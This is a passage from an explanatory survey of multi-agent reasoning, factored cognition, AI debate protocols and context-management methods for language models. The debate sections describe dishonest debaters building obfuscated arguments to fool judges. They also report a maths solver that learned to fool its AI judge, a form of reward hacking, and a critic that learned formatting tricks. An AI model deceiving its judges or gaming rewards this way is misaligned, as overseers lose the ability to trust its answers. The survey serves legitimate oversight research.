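They also show that a team can fail by sharing the wrong kind of information. One agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. As with the two coins, neither agent alone can tell whether they match, so both correctly report a 50 per cent chance of a match, and combining their reports adds no information. On 60 test cases that also involved capacity and temperature, the team got 44 right by combining probabilities and all 60 right by sharing the specifications.

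Agents that have to invent their own protocol do much worse than the theory allows. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the inputs of 30 tasks among 2 to 100 agents and let them decide what to send and to whom. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent only has to report one result. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, every agent may need information from every other. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open models tested, averaged a success rate of 62 per cent on the easiest tasks and 12 per cent on the hardest, where no team of 50 or more agents succeeded.

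Much of this was due to the division itself. With GPT-OSS-120B, another of the models, splitting the input between just two agents reduced the success rate by 15 to 49 per cent relative to a single agent with all of it. Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that agents collect the information they need but fail to put it together. Their evidence from the easiest tasks is that 88 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were close to correct, but that also fits a simpler explanation, that agents made small calculation errors. The hardest tasks were harder than many real ones because every agent had to give the complete answer.

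### Problems that stay slow

Most real jobs mix work that agents can share with work that has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from the 1960s about computers with several processors, gives the greatest possible gain in speed:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/w)

Here p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. If p is 90 per cent, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula gave a good upper limit on the speedup from small teams of coding agents, which gained almost nothing when most steps depended on one another.

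Amdahl's law takes p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, as given, but a better method can sometimes increase it, as pointer jumping does for a chain of addresses. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that for some problems no such method exists. They use sudoku as an example. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions because each square depends on others. A hundred easy puzzles might take as much total work as one hard one, but a hundred people would finish the easy ones far sooner.

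Their definition uses networks of logic gates. A problem is parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it with a number of layers that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input's length. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Following a chain of links is parallel by this definition, since pointer jumping covers 1,024 links in ten rounds. The difficulty there was getting information from one agent to another, whereas an inherently serial problem would stay slow even if every agent could see everything.

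A standard candidate for an inherently serial problem is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates in which each gate depends on earlier ones. A fast parallel method for this would give one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Another candidate is Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells in which each cell's colour depends on three cells in the row above. It has only eight rules, yet there is no known general way to find the colour of a cell in the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues think predicting the motion of many colliding particles and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial too.

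These claims are about exact answers in the worst case. Many sudokus, and probably many maths questions, have shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Agents can also check a written solution in parallel, because each agent needs to see only one step and the results it depends on. They could search for a solution in a similar way, by guessing every intermediate result and checking all the steps at once, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this is hopeless for long solutions.

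## Long arguments judged one piece at a time

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, many workers can do hard reasoning together, not just check it, even when each sees only a small, self-contained piece. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans call a piece self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what the whole task is. For example, one worker might solve an equation from a hard physics problem without knowing that it had anything to do with physics. In most teams, people do know the overall task, as everyone plotting the *Palau*'s course knew they were trying to find the ship's position.

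### A person who consults copies of himself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version in 2016. A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

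Suppose a town asks Hugh whether its reservoir will last the 90 days until the autumn rains. Hugh asks one copy how much usable water the reservoir holds, and the copy answers 900 million litres. He asks another how much the reservoir loses each day. That copy asks three more copies how much the town uses, how much evaporates and how much flows in. They answer 12 million, 3 million and 4 million litres a day, so the copy reports a net loss of 11 million. Hugh multiplies by 90, gets 990 million, and tells the town that the water will run out about eight days before the rains.

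The copy that looked up evaporation didn't need to know why anyone wanted the figure. But suppose the town bans hosepipes once the reservoir is half empty, and this might save enough water to last until the rains. Like the clocks in the vaccine case, the ban matters only when combined with facts that other copies have, so Hugh may never hear of it.

Nobody can build HCH, because it would need an unlimited number of perfect copies of a person. Christiano used it to think about a training method called iterated amplification. A person works with several copies of an AI system, developers train a new system to imitate what the group produces, and the person then works with copies of the new system. Developers can collect many more examples of ten minutes of human work than of ten years, and the ten-minute examples may be enough for training if the factored cognition hypothesis is true.

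### Ought's experiments with people

Goldhaber and Evans tested how much people could do in ten-minute turns, with help from Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of maths problems that usually require a computer program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. After ten minutes, each player handed over a document of notes and a partly written program to someone who had seen none of the work. The website could check any final answer automatically.

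Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but 15 of the problems had five players or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes each.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a bug in a single line of code. The program had grown so complex that nobody could find the bug in ten minutes. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that required no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The hypothesis requires pieces like this, but someone had to understand the problem well enough to identify them.

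Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, though they made no rigorous comparison. Players might have improved with practice, as some had already begun to label notes that later players could skip, or to spend their turns tidying the document. Goldhaber later wrote that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

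The relay was also an imperfect test of the hypothesis, since every player saw the original problem. Ought's later experiments hid it from some participants and asked them to check an expert's argument instead of solving a problem themselves. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes one of these experiments. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim with a few sub-claims and supported each with quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations as evidence against each step.

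Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some judges read a sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim and the sub-claims, and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the sub-claims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges checked two-level arguments, which had about four steps on average, the best rule for combining their verdicts accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose this unusual rule after seeing the results. It rejected a step if, roughly, even one judge thought it less than 23 per cent likely. A more ordinary rule, which rejected a step if the most sceptical quarter of judges rated it below 50 per cent, was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting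 every claim. Judges did not do clearly better with two-level arguments than with one-level ones.

Some mistakes came from cutting up the text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quoted passages, Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Someone who read his whole review could tell they were adults, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit in a 200-character rebuttal.

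Ought concluded that judges who see one step at a time can identify some bad arguments, but the method was unreliable even for arguments of a few steps. Ought hoped that larger arguments would work better, and that judges could eventually check claims about whole collections of books.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A new problem with larger arguments emerged in tests of debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question. One challenges a claim it thinks is wrong, its opponent defends that claim with smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a point that a judge can check. In a dispute about a large change to a program, for example, the last question might be which version of a library is installed. The judge has to settle only that question, however large the full argument would be. In theory this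 works for enormous arguments, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find a flaw.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests in which people debated physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

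A debater can use logic to build an argument for a false claim F in which each assertion is very likely to be true. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle, then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. A slightly more elaborate version of the trick splits each assertion again, giving four assertions of which one is false, then eight. After seven rounds there are 128, and each has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the false one.

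If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who inspects one step at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The judge must inspect 50 steps for an even chance and 90 steps for a 90 per cent chance. If many judges each pick a step at random without consulting one another, it takes 69 of them to reach an even chance and 230 to reach 90 per cent, whereas 100 judges assigned one to each step would cover the whole argument.

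High confidence in each step doesn't help much. Suppose the judges correctly believe that each of the 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right still depends on how the possible errors are related:

| Possible errors | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong, but nobody knows which | 0% |
| Each step may be wrong independently | 37% |
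| Either all the steps are wrong or none is | 99% |

A judge who sees a single step can't tell a correct argument from an obfuscated one. The judge can't rely on the debaters either, because a dishonest opponent can insist that a correct argument must have a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated one. Correct arguments can also be just as long. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for two physics questions had about 30 claims each when they were less than half finished.

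Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns prime numbers. A computer can quickly prove that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Everyone knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to show which, the honest debater would have to make progress on finding a factor, and no practical method for that is publicly known. They thought judges could learn to distrust this argument, since it replaces an easy question with much harder ones. They saw no such warning sign in the physics arguments.

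They concluded that we can trust a long argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive many flaws. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified in either of these ways. Experts are often rightly confident because they have seen many similar cases, but they may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check, however many people share the checking. This is a more basic objection to factored cognition than obfuscation is, because it applies even when everyone is honest.

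### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that an honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
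2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they are related. It might say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. Software works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If the estimator's earlier figure was off in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it was off in the other direction, the prover loses.
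5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that sub-claim. In the last round, a human judge's ruling takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator agrees with the prover's answer. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover that catches the estimator in an error late in the debate gains more than it lost earlier.

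Suppose a dishonest prover presents the argument with 100 steps. According to the estimator, the conclusion is false, exactly one step is wrong, and each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. It must now pick a step and bet against the 99 per cent figure. If it bets that the figure is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is right and loses 0.99 when the step is wrong, so its average gain is zero. To gain on average, it would have to know something about where the flaw is.

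In the actual protocol, the prover would divide such an argument into a few parts at a time. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

The estimator could use the same figures against a correct argument of 100 steps. An honest prover could then pick any step and win its bet, but it would gain only 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have a limited effect on the conclusion:

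P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance of error in any one sub-claim, and ρ is a number that depends on the argument. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and 60 out of 90 do. At least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of error, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing, however the errors are related. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

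Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. If an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds after the opening, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average reward to about

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1)

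So a prover that often gives wrong answers gets less reward than an honest one. If training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly, provided it has stable arguments for them. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

These results hold on average across questions, so the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The second result shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs it using the true answers at every step, so developers couldn't run that procedure and would have to hope that ordinary training finds one as good. The protocol also rejects many correct arguments, including most mathematical proofs, in which a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. For those, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check.

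Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The other can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors, or pick a sub-claim at random to debate further. If the claim about the drug is false, at least 15 of the 60 studies said to support it don't, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of landing on one of them. With three such levels of debate, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least one in 64. A full search would cover 729,000 sub-claims.

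This protocol works for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses only the judge's answers to individual questions can do substantially better. For the 100-step argument, this means the chance of finding the flaw is again 1 per cent, the same as from inspecting a step at random. So within this framework, developers can refuse to accept obfuscated arguments, but they have no quick way to find the flaw in one.

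### Experiments with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages of text. Training did not clearly improve the estimator, which was right about 60 per cent of the time. It barely changed the prover, whose sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou think the incentives in the theory don't translate well into training, but they don't regard their results as a refutation. They used very small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments.

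Other experiments in 2026 used stronger models and simpler debates, in which a judge reads the arguments from both sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, with another language model as the judge. When the judge marked solutions alone, its marks kept rising while the true accuracy peaked and then fell, because the solver was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic that argued against each solution closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the best accuracy reached with the judge alone and the best reached by training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned tricks, such as using bold type and capital letters. In early tests, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments.

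How much debate helps depends partly on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and maths with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that debate beat advice from a single model only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* reports that extra rounds of debate made weaker judges harder to fool.

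Debate seems to help human judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies. Human judges were right 41 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 58 per cent afterwards, while advice from a single model produced no gain. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

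These results are encouraging for debate, but they provide little evidence about factored cognition. The debates were short enough for one judge to read in full, so nobody had to assess a piece without seeing the rest. A direct test would give current models long arguments with hidden flaws and compare judges who see single steps with a judge who sees everything. Guan and Hou recommend such a test, but only after researchers get the training to work on easier cases.

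The hypothesis remains unproven in its general form, and Barnes and Christiano's work gives good reason to doubt it. It is more plausible for some kinds of task. If the steps are known in advance, nobody has to work out how to divide the problem, which was much of the difficulty in the relay. If a computer can check every step and how the steps fit together, it can easily find one flaw in 100 steps. If a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence, as with the drug studies, judges who check a few at random have a good chance of noticing if the conclusion is false.

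## One model working through many context windows

The relay players handed unfinished work to strangers every ten minutes. A language model does something similar when its work outgrows its context window, because it can continue only from what the software puts in the next window. The windows can run in sequence, each starting from what the last one left, or be nested, as when a model calls itself to read one document and report back.

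### Reasoning in short chunks

Many models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and all of it normally stays in the context. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested whether it needs to. In their method, Delethink, a model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning about a problem. The software then clears the context and puts back only the problem, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (in case they contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. Five rounds give 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, but the context never holds much more than 8,000.

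This saves computation because the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the context's length. In a single context, 24,000 tokens take about 24,000²/2 comparisons, or 288 million. With Delethink, each chunk takes about 8,000²/2 comparisons, or 32 million, and doubling the length of the reasoning only doubles the number of chunks, roughly. In millions of comparisons:

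| Tokens of reasoning | One context | 8,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 288 | 160 |
| 96,000 | 4,608 | 736 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 7,968 |

The right-hand column includes rereading the last 4,000 tokens after each cut. The overall saving is smaller because much of a model's other computation grows in proportion to length, with or without the cuts. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that Delethink reduces total computation by a factor of 17 for a million tokens. They also estimate that training a small model to reason for 96,000 tokens on average would occupy one H100, a widely used AI chip, for 7 months with Delethink instead of 27 without it.

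The model was trained on many competition maths problems. It made eight attempts at each, and training made the successful attempts more likely. An attempt that loses an important result at a cut will usually fail, so training should favour restating needed results before a cut, even without instructions to do so.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained the small model R1-Distill 1.5B in this way. On three maths competitions, it did at least as well as the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in one context. It also kept improving when they let it reason for up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model levelled off at about the length it had trained on.

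A third version, limited to a single window of 8,000 tokens, did only 5.5 per cent worse than Delethink, so problems that didn't need a cut accounted for much of the score. A later run is better evidence that reasoning can continue after a cut. With a limit of 96,000 tokens, the model scored 49 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens, a length that requires seven cuts.

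Larger models could work this way without special training. With 16,000-token chunks, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B did about as well as they normally do. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-OSS solved 161 when its reasoning was split into chunks and 159 when it wasn't. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human writing to restate results as they go. The part carried over is also quite long, at 4,000 tokens, or nearly ten textbook pages by their estimate.

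Crosswords were chosen as a task that might defeat the method, because a solver has to remember every word found so far. On 7 × 7 grids, the larger models did about as well with their reasoning cut into chunks as without, but on 14 × 14 grids they did worse. The small model also did worse throughout training with very short chunks of 2,000 tokens, which left only 1,000 to carry over.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) compared Delethink with its own method on a 4-billion-parameter model, and its own method did better at every length. The paper suggests that when a model is stuck on a hard problem, the end of its last attempt often isn't enough to help it make progress. However, it used Delethink without the training meant to make those last tokens useful.

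### Agents that summarise their own work

Keeping only the most recent text is riskier for an agent that uses tools, because a model can't reconstruct the contents of a file it read an hour ago the way it can often redo a lost step of algebra. Some earlier systems dropped the oldest messages or old tool results. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this brittle, because a detail that seemed incidental may matter later.

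When an agent summarises its own history, developers call it compaction. According to *Slipstream*, this is now routine, and agents do it well before the window is full because models get worse as their contexts grow. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent continues from its summary and a short stretch of its most recent history, and the researchers train it to write the summaries as well as do the task.

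*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that the summary is then the only record available to the agent or to later summaries. Losses therefore build up. If each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries. *RECAP* (2026) notes that when the task then fails, the result gives little indication of which summary caused the failure. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries become less predictable as contexts grow, and that coding agents spend time rediscovering what they had just learned.

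Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, measured how much accuracy this can lose. They tested agents on 150 questions about collections of 1,000 documents, each collection 6 to 11 million tokens long. A GPT-5 agent that summarised whenever its context filled up answered 70.5 per cent correctly. One that kept the documents outside its context and could go back to them answered 91.3 per cent correctly. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the figures were 38.0 and 44.7 per cent. To save money, they had a much weaker model write the GPT-5 agent's summaries, but this made little difference in a check on 20 questions.

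A summary can also help when a model handles a long context poorly. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 26 questions late in a long conversation but got them right after compaction, perhaps because the summary made the evidence easier to find. GPT-5 was much steadier, answering 76 of 100 questions from the right evidence at every stage.

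### Searching a text without reading all of it

Zhang and colleagues call the agent that could go back to the documents a recursive language model, or RLM. The software stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives the question, the length of the text and instructions for accessing parts of it. It then writes code, the environment runs it, and the model receives a shortened version of whatever the code prints. The code can also call a language model on any passage, thousands of times if necessary, and store the replies in more variables. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described programming environments that open other environments for subtasks.

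In one example, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents, 8.3 million tokens in all, and had to find out who won a beauty pageant. The question didn't name the pageant. It said that the contest was part of a town festival named after a vegetable stew with a salty condiment, in the festival's thirteenth year. The run went as follows:

1. GPT-5 wrote a keyword search. Besides "festival" and "beauty pageant", it looked for "dinengdeng" and "pinakbet", two Filipino stews that the question doesn't mention. The search took 0.2 seconds.
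2. One of the results looked promising, so GPT-5's code sent that document to a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, which read it and replied with a name.
3. GPT-5 had GPT-5-mini read the document again and confirm the year, the anniversary and the contest. A final call reduced the winner's full name to a first and last name, as the question required.

The answer was right and cost 8 cents. Having GPT-5-mini read every document would have cost about $2 at the prices Zhang and colleagues give. The search was cheap partly because GPT-5 could guess the stew from what it had learned in training. If the names in the documents had been unfamiliar, it would have had to search for more general words or have far more of the text read.

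Zhang and colleagues compared RLMs with GPT-5 alone and with OpenCode, a coding agent that also ran on GPT-5 and had the text in a file. One task was to answer questions about large programs, and another used the collections of documents. The other two used long lists of trivia questions, each labelled with the number of the user who asked it. The model had to sort the questions into categories such as "location" and "abbreviation", then either report overall statistics or list every pair of users who met some condition. The scores are out of 100, and the last column gives the average cost per question for an RLM with calls.

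| Task | Tokens of input | GPT-5 alone | OpenCode | RLM without calls to other models | RLM with calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | $0.11 |
| Documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | $0.99 |
| Statistics | 131,000 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | $0.43 |
| Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 | $0.33 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in its window of 272,000 tokens. On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the context, which OpenCode did just as well. The calls to other models mattered more on the last two, which require judging every line. RLMs have a further advantage on the pairs task, where the answer can contain thousands of pairs. The code can build the list in a variable and return it, so the model doesn't have to write it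 out.

The calls can be nested more deeply, so that each one gets its own programming environment and can make further calls. With three levels, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose from 58 to 76. Qwen3-Coder mostly did worse with deeper nesting because it made more programming errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

RLMs can divide up reasoning as well as text. LongCoT-mini is a set of long problems made of linked sub-problems, in subjects from chess to chemistry. GPT-5.2 solved 39 per cent of them alone and 51 per cent as an RLM, although its maths score fell from 26 to 6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then instructed the RLM to list the sub-problems in one call, solve each in a separate call given only that sub-problem and the earlier answers it depended on, and check every answer before using it. With these instructions, it solved 66 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved only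 29 per cent when it received similar advice without the programming environment.

This is evidence for factored cognition, since no call that solved a sub-problem included the whole problem. But many of the problems already came with their sub-problems written out, so the model didn't have to divide them itself. When GPT-5.2 worked alone, it also couldn't run code, which may explain some of the difference.

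### When nesting goes wrong

In one failed run on the pairs task, Qwen3-Coder sent the trivia questions to other calls in batches of 100, found 131 users who met the condition and built the list of pairs. It had the answer in a variable and tried to return it, but the software didn't accept the attempt. The model then checked the list several times, repeated the whole process five times and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12. Zhang and colleagues also had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because without the warning it made thousands for simple tasks.

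*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) criticises RLMs for having no structured record of what they have established and no principled rule for when to stop. With either, the failed run might have produced the right answer.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using 20 questions for each condition. In one test, the models had to find a number hidden in a long text. Both always succeeded alone, but they scored 85 and 90 per cent as RLMs with one level of calls. With two levels, DeepSeek scored 70 per cent and took an average of 344.5 seconds per question, compared with 3.6 seconds alone. When asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

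The other test was the statistics task, with at most 65,536 tokens of input. Kimi K2 scored 87 per cent alone and 60 per cent as an RLM, partly because it sometimes returned a piece of code instead of an answer. DeepSeek improved from 0 to 42 per cent. According to Wang's notes, DeepSeek alone had found the answers but lost the marks by writing long explanations instead of using the required format, so the improvement doesn't show that it needed help with long texts.

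Twenty questions per condition are too few to support Wang's conclusion that a second level of calls makes models overthink, since on the statistics task each model gave only one or two fewer correct answers with two levels than with one. The results do suggest that an RLM is a poor choice when the text fits comfortably in the window and the model can already do the task.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

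Delethink works even though the model loses most of its earlier text. A model can also do badly with all of the earlier text in its context. Laban and Hayashi (2025) found this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting up instructions that models normally handle well. In one, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user asks how long Jay will take and then gives the facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours, and must then abandon that answer.

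Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models and six kinds of task, using another model to play the user. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average than when the models got the full instruction at once. The models kept 95 per cent of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Their best attempts were 16 per cent worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Models often answered too early, guessed at missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers. A final message that repeated all the pieces raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for the full instruction.

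Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19. Stronger models released since then may lose less.

Li and colleagues also tested how much harm the models' own earlier replies did. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when the model had to write commands for other software, but it hurt on programming tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even with mistakes.

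Some failed conversations would have succeeded on a second attempt even without edits, but in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited histories did much better than a rerun with the original ones. In 76 of 157 failed conversations, replacing a single reply was enough to get the right answer.

Splitting a question also affects what an agent finds when it searches. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on questions that required several linked facts, giving them one clue at a time. Scores fell by 17 per cent when the models relied on their own knowledge. When software searched a set of documents for them, scores fell by 12 per cent if the search used all the user's messages so far and by 16 per cent if it used only the latest. The latest message might refer only to "that film", which is a poor search term. Repeating the earlier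 clues almost removed the loss with some search methods.

### What has to survive a cut

The "Markovian" in Aghajohari and colleagues' title refers to processes in which the future depends on the past only through the present state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) points out that shortening a history doesn't by itself produce such a state. If h is everything an agent has seen and done, and φ(h) is what it carries across the cut, then whenever φ(h) = φ(h′),

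P(next result, reward | h, a) = P(next result, reward | h′, a)

for every action a. In other words, if two histories lead to the same notes, any action must have the same prospects after either. Suppose one agent has restarted a faulty server without success and another hasn't tried. If both write only "the server still returns errors", their successors will do the same thing next, even though a restart is much less likely to help the first.

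How much information an agent has to carry from one context window to the next depends on the task. To add up a long list, it needs only the running total and its place in the list, but to solve a crossword, it needs every word found so far. This is true whether it carries the information as text or as a model's internal numbers.

An agent also needs to know where the information came from. If it guesses that a database is at fault and its summary records the guess as a fact, its successor can't tell that it was a guess. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a method that checks whether each item in a new summary came from a tool result or from memory the agent had already accepted, and removes reasoning supported by neither. A similar check might have helped the models that relied on their own early guesses about Jay's snowballs.

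A successor can't ask its predecessor a question, as it could if the two agents were working at the same time. The predecessor has to write its notes without knowing what the successor will need, like Chu and Shen's agent, which had to send all 64 table entries because it didn't know which its partner needed. If the predecessor keeps the original material in a file or variable, it only has to note where to look. But the successor must also have a reason to look. An agent that reads "above 8 °C since 15:00 on Monday" in its notes won't reopen the temperature log to check the time zone unless something suggests that the clock might be wrong.

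## A million-step puzzle solved one step per agent

In some tasks, the notes an agent leaves for its successor can be short and complete. Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With the right strategy, someone who takes over partway through needs to know only where the disks are and which one moved last.

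The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the puzzle with twenty disks, using new agents for every move. Their system, MAKER, made no wrong moves.

### Why one long chain fails

If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of making s moves without a mistake is pˢ. At 99.9 per cent per move, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 moves and practically no chance of getting through a million. To have an even chance of solving the puzzle with twenty disks, it would have to average no more than about one mistake in every 1.5 million moves.

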